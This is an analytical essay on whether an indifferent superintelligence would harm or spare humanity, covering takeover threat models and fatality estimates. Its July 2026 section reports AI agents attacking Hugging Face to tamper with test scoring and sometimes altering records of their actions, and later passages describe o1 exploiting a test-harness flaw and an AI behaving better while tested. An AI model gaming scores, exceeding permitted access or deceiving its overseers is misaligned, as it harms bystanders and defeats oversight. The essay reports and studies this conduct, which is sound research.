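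The outcome therefore depends on whether a superintelligence could grow much faster than a human economy. If it could build factories that built more factories, and doubled its energy use every year from humanity's present level, it would reach the last row in under 13 years. The calculation assumes such growth is possible, and we have no evidence that it is. If it is, growth alone would be enough to reach that level, without new physics or any hostile act.

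An indifferent optimiser would still have reasons to limit the heat, because computers need cooling and engines are less efficient in warm surroundings. But machines and people can tolerate different temperatures. An ideal engine running at 600 kelvin would fall from 52 to 43 per cent efficiency if its surroundings warmed from 15 to 70 °C. The optimiser might accept that loss, or it might move its hottest industries into space. Either way, it would decide based on what its machines needed, and people would be able to live with the result only by coincidence.

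People on the way to such a world would keep some influence. An optimiser that ignored them would not stop a city from building cooled shelters or moving its inhabitants towards the poles, and those choices would affect who survived. But people would have fewer and worse options every year, even though nobody had set out to take any away.

### What people have done to other species

People are already in the optimiser's position relative to other animals. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, found that crops and livestock now use more than a third of the world's land and nearly 75 per cent of its fresh water. Wild animals need the same land and water, so these are close to the shared resource in the theorem.

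IPBES also ranked the direct causes of nature's decline over the past 50 years. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), changes in land and sea use rank first, followed by the direct exploitation of organisms (which includes hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. Robert Watson, a former chair of IPBES, told the United States Congress that the main cause on land has been the conversion of wild habitats into farms to feed people (Watson, 2019). Farmers clear forests to make fields, and the loss of whatever lived there is a side effect.

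Direct exploitation is different because hunters and fishers target the animals, though they rarely want to eliminate the species. A fishing crew wants fish for food and would like there to be more next year. This is closer to an AI that has a use for people's atoms than to one that overlooks people. People have seldom made extermination itself the goal, although they did with wolves in much of Europe and North America.

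Gorillas are the usual example in discussions of AI. They are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists both gorilla species as critically endangered on its Red List. Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

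Gorillas, however, are a less clear example of harm by indifference than writers on AI sometimes assume, because some of the harm is deliberate. The IUCN's assessments list illegal hunting as a leading threat, along with disease, especially Ebola, and the loss of forest to farms and mines. Some hunters shoot gorillas for meat, while others catch them by accident in snares set for antelope. A farmer who clears the forest may never see a gorilla. All of these people endanger gorillas, though hardly any of them want gorillas to die out.

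The mountain gorilla, a subspecies, has done better. The IUCN moved it out of the critically endangered class in 2018, after its numbers grew from about 680 to more than 1,000 in a decade. Rangers patrol against poachers, and vets treat injured animals and remove snares. As far as anyone can tell, these gorillas mostly get what they want. But people still decide where the park ends and how many tourists may visit, so the gorillas have not regained any influence.

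Their recovery is also the main weakness of the analogy. People protect some species at their own expense, which an indifferent optimiser would never do. The IPBES release, as reproduced by the International Environment Forum, reports progress in conserving nature as well as decline. IPBES also found that the decline is less severe or absent in many areas that Indigenous peoples and local communities manage. People are about equally capable everywhere, so these differences must come from what they value and how they organise themselves. So we can't treat the fate of other species as a measure of what greater intelligence does to the less intelligent.

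The analogy has other gaps. Humanity would start from a stronger position than gorillas, which didn't design people and can't bargain, sue or form an army. But people need pollinating insects, fertile soil and a stable climate, which gives them a selfish reason to leave part of the living world intact. A machine economy might need none of these. The record does show that a powerful party can do great harm to weaker ones without bearing them ill will, but it doesn't show how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent.

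### An AI case from July 2026

Present AI systems are far from superintelligent, but they have already harmed outsiders while pursuing something else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on computer security problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

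METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators read the reasoning that the agents had written down as they worked, to find out why each had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could trick or tamper with the scoring. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face.

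This fits Russell's description well, because the agents were pursuing a score that left out one variable, the company's security. They broke in deliberately as a means to their end, so this isn't purely a side effect. But they were indifferent to the damage to the company, much as a farmer who burns down a forest starts the fire on purpose but is indifferent to the gorillas.

The evidence about motives is also limited. An agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that they didn't notice the model lying but weren't confident they would have caught it.

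Hugging Face survived, and OpenAI has since slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring. People could still notice these agents, investigate them and change how they were run, which is the kind of correction the theorem requires. The agents had also made some attempts to alter the records of their actions. The investigators concluded that the agents only rarely did this to deceive people, and mostly did it because of the automatic scorer.

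## How an indifferent optimiser differs from an indifferent natural process

People have always lived among forces far stronger than they are and indifferent to them. A large river in flood carries more power than a town can produce, yet the town's levees still affect how many streets flood. Gravity kills people who fall, but people also use it to run water mills. Perhaps people could also keep some influence over what happens if a superintelligence ignored them, but to judge that, we need to know why they keep it when they live beside a river.

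### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked what kind of opponent scientists face when they look for order in the world, and he described two devils. The *Manichaean* devil, named after an ancient religion in which good and evil are rival powers, is determined to win. He bluffs, keeps his methods secret, and changes them when anyone starts to work them out. The *Augustinian* devil, named after the theologian Augustine, is only a measure of human weakness. People may need all their resources to understand him, but once they do, he won't change his methods to confuse them again.

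Wiener thought that nature was like the second devil. He quoted Einstein's remark that the Lord is subtle but not simply mean, and took it to mean that the forces of nature don't bluff. A physicist can therefore repeat an experiment for years without nature discovering the method and responding. One good idea in physics can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a chess player can lose the game through one mistake. Wiener said he had done effective work in science even though carelessness at critical moments kept spoiling his chess.

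He also warned that the habit of treating an opponent as honourable, which scientists need, makes them easy to fool in war and politics. Someone who tests an AI the way an engineer tests a steel beam could be fooled in the same way, because an AI, unlike a beam, might recognise the test and behave better while it lasts.

### Rocks, cobras and a pursuer

John Milnor (1951) studied criteria for choosing a move when the other player is nature in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The result depends on the player's move and on the state of the world, such as the height of this year's flood, but no opponent gains from the player's loss. A town council can then decide how cautious to be, for example by building for a typical flood or for the worst one imaginable. If an enemy controlled the water, planning for a typical flood would be foolish, because the enemy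 would choose the worst flood they could.

The entry on *Game Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a river with three bridges. The first bridge is safe. At the second, falling rocks kill one traveller in ten, and at the third, cobras kill one in five. A traveller who knows these figures should use the safe bridge. But suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far side at a bridge of her choice. If the fugitive reasons that the safe bridge is best, the pursuer can reason the same way and wait there.

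The fugitive's best strategy is to choose a bridge at random, with the right odds. If the pursuer wants the fugitive dead and doesn't mind how, those odds are about 30 per cent for the safe bridge, 33 per cent for the rocks and 37 per cent for the cobras. The fugitive then survives about 60 per cent of the time, whichever bridge the pursuer picks. Without the pursuer, the fugitive could always survive by taking the safe bridge. Her presence makes it the bridge to use least often, although the bridges themselves haven't changed. If she could predict the fugitive's choice, choosing at random wouldn't help.

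An indifferent optimiser differs from both an adversary and a natural process. It isn't targeting anyone, but it might have only some of the several properties that make a natural process such as a river manageable.

### What makes a river manageable

People can learn how a river behaves, and learning this doesn't change its behaviour. Even where chaos makes exact forecasts impossible, floods recur at fairly stable rates, so a town with a century of records can decide how high to build. An optimiser also obeys physical laws, and people may be able to predict its results from its goal. But its methods will change whenever it finds better ones, even if nobody is opposing it. Ten years of records of where a machine digs may become useless once it invents a new way of digging. Such changes can take away people's control, which depends on knowing how a process will respond to their actions.

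A river also doesn't look for ways around what people build. A levee narrows the channel and makes the same flood rise higher, but the river responds in the same way each time and engineers can calculate the effect. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it along the way. By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system. If someone puts a barrier in its path, it stops there. If the valley also contains an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts the ball over the barrier.

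Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, says that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to make changes. For example, a barrier that reliably controls the ball gives Flint's robot one more problem to solve. Flint considers this a difference of degree, with many systems between the ball and the robot, and it doesn't require the robot to have feelings about whoever built the barrier.

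The third difference is that an optimiser can use the energy and materials it gains to get more. A river doesn't get better at collecting rain after a wet year, so a family that moves uphill can expect to stay dry. People who move away from an optimiser may eventually have nowhere left to go. Fires and weeds also spread, but they stop at bare rock, while an optimiser could look for a way to use it.

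Some optimisers might not expand much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, points out that an agent has much less to gain from power if each further resource is worth less to it than the last. An agent whose goals end on a certain date cares about power only until then. He also distinguishes agents that would accept power if it had no downsides, even ethical ones, from those that actively try to become dictators. He considers the claim that AI systems will strongly converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, though he still finds the risk disturbingly high. His examples weaken the analogy with a spreading fire. But an agent with a modest goal can still take a lot of resources, as the smelting company did when it stored half a river to be sure of filling an order for 50 tonnes.

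The last difference, which Flint calls *retargetability*, seems to favour the optimiser. A tiny physical change to the robot's memory could give it a new goal, such as getting the ball to the highest point of the valley, but no tiny change to the ball would do that. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

Rivers lack this property, but people can manage them by changing the landscape. If farmers dig a channel, the water still runs downhill, but it now runs to their fields. A similar detour might not hold an optimiser, which would leave the channel if it found a better route. People would do better to change its goal, which in principle could take much less effort than digging. Flint also notes that the robot has new weaknesses, since cutting a wire or altering a single bit in the wrong place could disable it.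 So people may have more influence over the machine than over a river if they can open it and understand how it works, and less if they can't. The machine has a reason to keep them out, because if they changed its goal, it would no longer pursue its present one.

### Bacteria and breeders

Natural selection has some of these properties but no foresight. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he arrived at his general idea of optimisation by comparing human intelligence, natural selection and an imaginary device from a story he was writing. But he objects strongly when people treat intelligence and selection as nearly the same, because selection is blind and has to try everything in reality, whereas an intelligent planner can test a move in its imagination first.

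Selection does react to countermeasures. When people use an antibiotic, the bacteria that happen to resist it survive and multiply. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria and, for each of two drugs, one in a hundred million of them is resistant. If a doctor gives the first drug alone, about ten bacteria survive. If they grow back to a billion, about ten of those will also resist the second drug, so that drug will fail too. If the doctor gives both drugs together, a bacterium has to resist both to survive. Only one in 10 quadrillion does, so the chance that the infection contains even one is about one in ten million.

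Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, which works because bacteria can't prepare for a drug they haven't met. An opponent with foresight could find out which drugs the doctor planned to use and prepare for them, or attack the factory that made them.

People can also redirect selection without editing genes. A farmer who keeps seed only from the largest plants changes which plants reproduce, and over many generations the crop gets larger. So selection follows rules that people can learn, reacts to what they do, spreads where it can and can be redirected, yet people have done fairly well against it, mostly by thinking ahead. They would lose that advantage against a superintelligence, which would think ahead better than they do.

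### A dike with one flaw

Suppose a town's dike has ten equal segments, one of which has a hidden flaw. A storm surge strikes one segment at random and breaks through only if it hits the flawed one, which happens one time in ten. An enemy who inspects the dike beforehand attacks the flawed segment and breaks through every time, and can do this with the same force as the surge.

The two threats also differ in how much each repair helps. If three segments were flawed, the surge would have a 30 per cent chance of breaking through, and each repair would reduce that by ten percentage points. The first two repairs would achieve nothing against the enemy, who needs only one flaw, so the town would be safe only after the third. Incomplete work can therefore give people some protection against natural forces, but it may give them none against a capable opponent. The town can also repair a flaw that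 a surge has exposed, knowing that the next surge won't be aimed at another.

Suppose that a machine is dredging gravel from the riverbed and has no interest in the town. It digs where the gravel is, and the gravel's location is unrelated to the flaw's. If the digging strains one segment, the dike fails one time in ten, just as it does in the surge. Then the machine finds richer gravel under the fields behind the dike, but the dike blocks its barges. It inspects all ten segments and cuts through the flawed one because that takes the least work. The town floods as surely as if an enemy had attacked it, although the machine is as indifferent to the townspeople as before.

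So an indifferent machine can come into conflict with people without any change in its goal. It only has to find that something people do, or have built, affects whether it achieves that goal. If the council posts guards on the dike, the machine has a reason to predict what they will do. Something similar seems to have happened with the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, often to learn how their test was scored.

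A machine that fights the town over its dike might still ignore whom the townspeople marry and what they sing. People's influence would therefore be most secure over matters that made no difference to the machine. If they found a way to affect something it wanted, such as the price of its fuel, they would give it a reason to take that influence away. A river has no goals to protect, so a town that learns to divert more of its water simply has more water.

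### People as possible rivals

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a version of this argument that doesn't require people to obstruct anything. If humanity has just built one superintelligence, it might build another, and the second could be a serious problem for the first even if people themselves were not. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than making everything the first one builds safe from whatever people make next. He thinks it would also be easier than monitoring everyone, because people would keep trying to defeat the monitors. On this view, an indifferent system would act against people because of what they could do, even if they were doing nothing at the time.

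In the comments, Paul Christiano replied with an estimate that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to every human, and argued that this would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive.

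Some commenters doubted that human-built rivals would be much of a threat to a superintelligence. One argued that it would be far better than people at building the next superintelligence, so it should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. A reader replied that it could have both problems. The first commenter accepted that human-built rivals might matter if progress levelled off soon after machines overtook people, because latecomers could then catch up. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without it would not build a rival any time soon, but conceded that most people need global supply chains to survive.

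Christiano's figures are guesses, but the reply seems strong against the claim that a mature superintelligence would *have* to kill people for its own safety. It is weaker for a system that has only just overtaken people. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict. The risk of an AI killing people for its own safety is therefore probably greatest early on, when people could still build a serious rival and guarding them would use a noticeable share of the system's resources.

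The reply also gives much more reason to expect that people would keep their lives than that they would keep their influence. If an AI officer follows each resident of a town, the superintelligence is not ignoring them. The officers would have to stop people from building powerful AI, and perhaps from making the chips and running the laboratories that could lead to it. People might still decide a great deal else, but they would have been outoptimised over who builds the next superintelligence, as completely as the town that lost its water to the city.

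A completely indifferent system might not choose to guard people, even if guarding them took very few resources. If guarding them took a trillionth of its resources and killing them took half as much, it would have a reason to kill them. Christiano thinks that because the amounts are so small, it is important whether the system cares about people even slightly, though a system that does is no longer indifferent.

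### Useful people and cheap detours

People could matter to the system by helping it reach its goals. Suppose it needs fuel and the townspeople run the only refinery. It then has a reason to keep them alive and working, but also to make sure they never strike, leave or sell the fuel to anyone else. Farmers feed their cows and fence them in for similar reasons. Being useful can therefore bring people more interference than being irrelevant would, although it also gives them bargaining power while the system can't do without them.

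Soares uses cows to argue that this protection is temporary. He says people haven't replaced cows partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's materials into something more useful. He thinks cow numbers might collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat.

People are safer as an obstacle that isn't worth removing. Suppose the gravel behind the dike is worth 100 to the dredging machine, and cutting through the flawed segment takes effort worth 20, for a gain of 80. Another deposit further away is worth 70 and takes 20 to reach, for a gain of 50. If the machine can work only one site, it cuts the dike. But if the town repairs the flaw, and cutting through the sound segment takes 60, the gain falls to 40 and the machine works the other deposit. An enemy who also valued the flood itself at 30 would still cut the dike, for a gain of 70. An imperfect defence is therefore enough against an indifferent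 optimiser if it makes some other plan more attractive.

This is an advantage over facing an enemy, but it depends on the machine having to choose. Soares argues that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth's living things, so it would harvest the living things if they contain more energy than it takes to extract, even though the Sun has far more. In the same way, if the dredging machine can build a second fleet of barges, it will take the distant gravel and then cut the repaired dike as well, since 100 is still more than 60.

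The advantage also shrinks as the machine improves. If all its costs fall to a tenth, cutting a sound segment costs 6 and reaching the other deposit costs 2. Even a machine that can work only one site would now gain 94 by cutting the dike but only 68 by going elsewhere. To make the other site the better choice again, the town would need a dike more than five times as hard to cut.

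## Whether people would be spared because sparing them is cheap

The dredging machine cut the repaired dike too once it had barges to spare. Some people expect abundance to protect people instead. They argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could take everything it wanted from the rest of it and leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky says this claim is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The dispute that followed is mostly about whether a system that barely cares about people would give up a very small fraction of its resources to spare them.

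### Seventy-seven dollars

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a system with no concern for people would harvest both the Sun and Earth's living things. He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. By that figure, everything alive on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. An indifferent system would still have a use for that energy, and might burn it quickly because a faster start could let its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

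Suppose instead that the system left living things alone but surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Earth would then freeze unless the system left a gap for it. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) gives the price of that gap. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth's share of the light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the Sun at its centre and Earth on its surface:

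share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)²

Here r is Earth's radius, 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 billion metres. The share is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but he still wouldn't send the money.

Yudkowsky means the comparison to refute only the step from "the solar system is large" to "superintelligences will leave people alone even if they don't care about them". He isn't claiming that Arnault never does any good, and he argues elsewhere that an AI is unlikely to care about people. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends on whether he wants one, and very little on his having $170 billion. If he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after 2.2 billion purchases, and there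 are far more things than that to buy.

Conversely, keeping people alive would take very little of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, equivalent to a thirtieth of a cent out of Arnault's fortune. Growing food would take much more, because crops capture little of the light that falls on them, but a system that wanted people alive could supply that even in a much smaller solar system than ours.

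One reader objected that people would be asking to keep something they already have. In that reader's version, Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and builds it into his fortune, and the founder asks for $77 a year as a pension. Many billionaires would agree because they felt some obligation to the founder. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that the AI would be indifferent to people, but it doesn't show that an indifferent AI would spare them.

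The argument also assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another, because they want systems that solve hard problems. He says that training a system to solve them also trains it to persist. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test equipment, used it to start a fresh copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. That behaviour falls far short of trying to capture all the Sun's light, but the argument needs only one system that would try, provided that the others don't stop it.

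### A billionth of everything

Paul Christiano accepts that a system with no concern for people might kill them for their resources. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of what it would have anyway. He argued that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources.

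For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. The waste-heat calculation suggests that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or protect them first. Christiano guesses that this would take about a month rather than a year. If the resources within an AI's reach slip away evenly over ten billion years, it would lose a ten-billionth of them by waiting a year and a little under a hundred-billionth by waiting a month.

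A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Christiano's examples are protecting the environment, respecting gods that the spenders are fairly sure don't exist, and treating fictional characters well. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would have no comparable preference about the civilisation that built it. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems could get such a preference from the human writing they learn from, since most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and was completely safe.

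An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them, or scans of their brains, because it expected to meet distant aliens who would trade something for them. It might even keep them for civilisations it could never contact, through *acausal trade*, in which each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other is doing the same.

Soares replied that he had written about an *utterly* indifferent system, and that whether an AI would care a little was a separate question. Another commenter, who largely agreed with Christiano, thought the distinction mattered a great deal to the public, because most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain would therefore mislead them if it isn't. Soares did not accept that he was misleading anyone, but he added a note to the top of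 his post saying which question it answered.

### People, or something like them

Soares is closer to Christiano on whether an AI would care about humans at all than the titles of his posts suggest. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects that such an AI would build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He compares it to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

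Yudkowsky and Soares develop this idea in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other, so an AI with a slight wish to preserve humanity might also alter people to suit its tastes. Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could interpret this in ruinous ways. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

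Christiano had already answered a version of this in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another post by Soares. He wrote that if ordinary people were trying to help a weaker species and it hated their plan, they would try something else. Attempts to respect someone's preferences usually leave room for that person to decide. He thinks an AI could avoid doing something people consider as bad as murder without having a perfect theory of what is good for them.

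This seems a strong reply for the worst cases. People can say they don't want to die or have their minds rewritten, and a system that cared about their wishes at all could easily find this out. The supplement lists many ways caring could go wrong, but the number of ways doesn't determine how likely that is. If most of the systems people might actually build asked before acting, the length of the list wouldn't matter much. The reply is weaker against slow changes. Soares worries that people could agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start, and asking them along the way wouldn't prevent that.

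A harder objection in the same discussion came from a reader who loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their money to end it, yet would not mind a future without chickens. Similarly, an AI could care about people's welfare and still see no reason for there to be people. A commenter on Soares's earlier post had described a motive that avoids this difficulty, which is respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with this motive would have no desire to create humans, but it would avoid harming the ones it found. Several participants doubted that such respect would survive long reflection, because a mind might see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones that could exist. Christiano replied that he didn't expect humans to give up 99 per cent of their kindness that way, however long they thought about it.

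Because sparing people would take few resources, an AI's preferences would decide whether it did so, but even small preferences could be cruel. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, and said they might prefer that the AI kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could well have wishes about people that conflict with their own. He disputed only the prediction that it would kill them because it didn't care either way.

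### When a slight preference buys nothing

Suppose a shopper values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If both cost the same and she never tires of peaches, she buys only peaches, rather than spending a hundredth of her money on apples. In the same way, an AI could slightly prefer that people live and still devote no resources to keeping them alive, because it always has a better use for those resources.

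A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter reasons that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing everyone, since eight billion is far more than the solar system is worth to it.

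But the delay would lose the AI more than one solar system. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a billionth of the total is 400 billion stars, and even a trillionth is 400 million. The AI in the example would give up at most eight million stars, so in either case it would kill everyone, even though it sincerely prefers not to.

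Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, says he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much a billionth is. He thinks people care in this way. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. That is plausible, though probably more because people feel that killing the inhabitants is out of bounds than because of how they value a galaxy. The dispute is therefore partly about the form of an AI's preferences. An AI that treats killing people as something it doesn't do will give up any reasonable amount of resources to spare them, whereas one that adds up the value of everything and picks the highest total could easily kill them despite caring about them slightly.

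### How Greenblatt reaches 50 per cent

In notes published by Redwood Research in 2025, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems that defy their developers' intentions had already seized effectively all power. He expects about 50 per cent of living people to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. The figures don't include the chance of such a takeover. They are one researcher's rough guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

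He starts with the danger from industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85 per cent chance that it has at least a slight reason, either because it cares a little or because somebody else would give it something in return for people's survival. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough. Multiplying 85 per cent by the remaining 80 per cent gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70. He also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares enough to use over a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive, and some chance that it doesn't want to expand quickly. These raise the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75 per cent.

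In the other 25 per cent of cases, expansion kills a large share of people, and in 15 of those 25 it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | about 25% of people on average | 5% |
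| All causes | about 50% of people on average | about 25% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or roughly 25. He guesses that in the remaining 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, which adds 26 points and brings the average death toll to about 50 per cent.

Greenblatt's definitions matter here because Soares and Christiano disagreed over altered humans. He counts a person as dead if the AI turns them into someone very different without their informed consent, or if it replaces them with a computer copy of their brain and they would not accept this on reflection. His definitions therefore already cover much of what worries Soares, yet he still estimates a far lower chance of extinction.

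The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people. The commenter with the stars would put that chance no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. If we use 12 per cent instead and assume that a slight reason fails to save people 15 per cent of the time, the chance that expansion kills a large share of people rises from 25 to about 90 per cent. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how likely an AI is to have such a reason, and two people who followed the same reasoning gave estimates that differed by a factor of about seven.

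Greenblatt's own estimate has also changed. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, soon moved closer to a third, and later thought 20 per cent might be nearer. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. The two men had considered many of the same arguments, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

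### Hurry and rivalry

Only a patient AI would lose little by waiting. Suppose an AI values anything it gets next year 1 per cent less than the same thing this year. If it waits a month, it loses about a twelfth of 1 per cent of the value of all it hopes for. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth, and its concern for people would have to be stronger by the same factor to save them. Greenblatt notes, however, that most forms of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from an empire that takes years to build, and more reason to accept a deal that people offer it now.

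Rivalry between AI systems can make sparing people a bigger sacrifice, even if all the AIs are patient. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their factories every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters for people. Its rival is then twice its size, and its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. If both stop for the same month, each still has half and has lost only a month of growth, which matters little to a patient AI. People's survival could therefore depend on whether the AIs can agree to pause together and trust each other to do it.

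Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A weak AI might also kill a great many people while taking power, for instance by carrying out threats. Slight concern for people would not stop it, because it would lose far more than a billionth of its resources if it were defeated. But Greenblatt points out that a weak AI may need human allies for a while, and could lose their help by killing people on a large scale.

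Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. That would seem to improve people's chances, since an AI without rivals would give up the least by sparing them. He is still pessimistic because he thinks the AI probably wouldn't want to. Christiano thinks AIs may well want to spare people but be too busy fighting to do it. People's prospects would be worse than in either forecast if AIs were both fighting each other and unwilling to spare people.

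Finally, an AI might want to keep people alive but never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations hardly ever carry out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, because someone still has to plan and supervise them. A company may sincerely want to save a rare moth on its building site and still build there without protecting it. He thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely from an AI that is already managing a vast industrial expansion.

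### The book and its critics

*Resources for Chapter 5* notes that the book discusses why an AI wouldn't leave people alone in so big a universe. Despite the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that death is certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would mention that at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it overwhelmingly more likely that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill everyone.

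*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allows, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including a preference for free people getting what they want. This is close to Christiano's view of how slight concern could arise. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the preference would have to be of exactly the right kind, and they doubt it would survive once the AI started to revise itself. They offer no calculation comparable to Greenblatt's, so we can't be sure which of his numbers they would change the most, but it is presumably the 85 per cent.

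Reviewers have questioned how firmly anyone can hold such a view. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers its case unproven. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides on the question of sparing people. Nobody has watched a superintelligence decide what to do with a weaker species, so experience can't yet contradict Greenblatt's 85 per cent or his commenter's 12.

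The title question of Joe Carlsmith's critique, on the same list, is how human-like the motivations of a safe AI need to be. Researchers can begin to study this with present systems by testing whether a model will accept slightly worse results on its own task to avoid harming a bystander, and whether it still does so when the task gets harder or the stakes rise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did badly by this standard, but their behaviour is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might have quite different preferences and far more time to consider them.

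### Life on a reserve

If Christiano is right and the AI gives up a billionth of its resources to spare people, it does so by accepting a delay. People would get whatever the AI preserves, rather than a billionth of the universe, which would be four galaxies. Greenblatt expects that keeping Earth as it is would delay the AI more than keeping people alive in shelters, and that shelters would delay it more than running computer copies of their brains. An AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and move everyone into shelters.

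People who were spared might live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that farm animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to treat them badly. If it kept them at all, it could give them whatever quality of life their small share of matter and energy allowed. But they could never grow as capable as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than they had.

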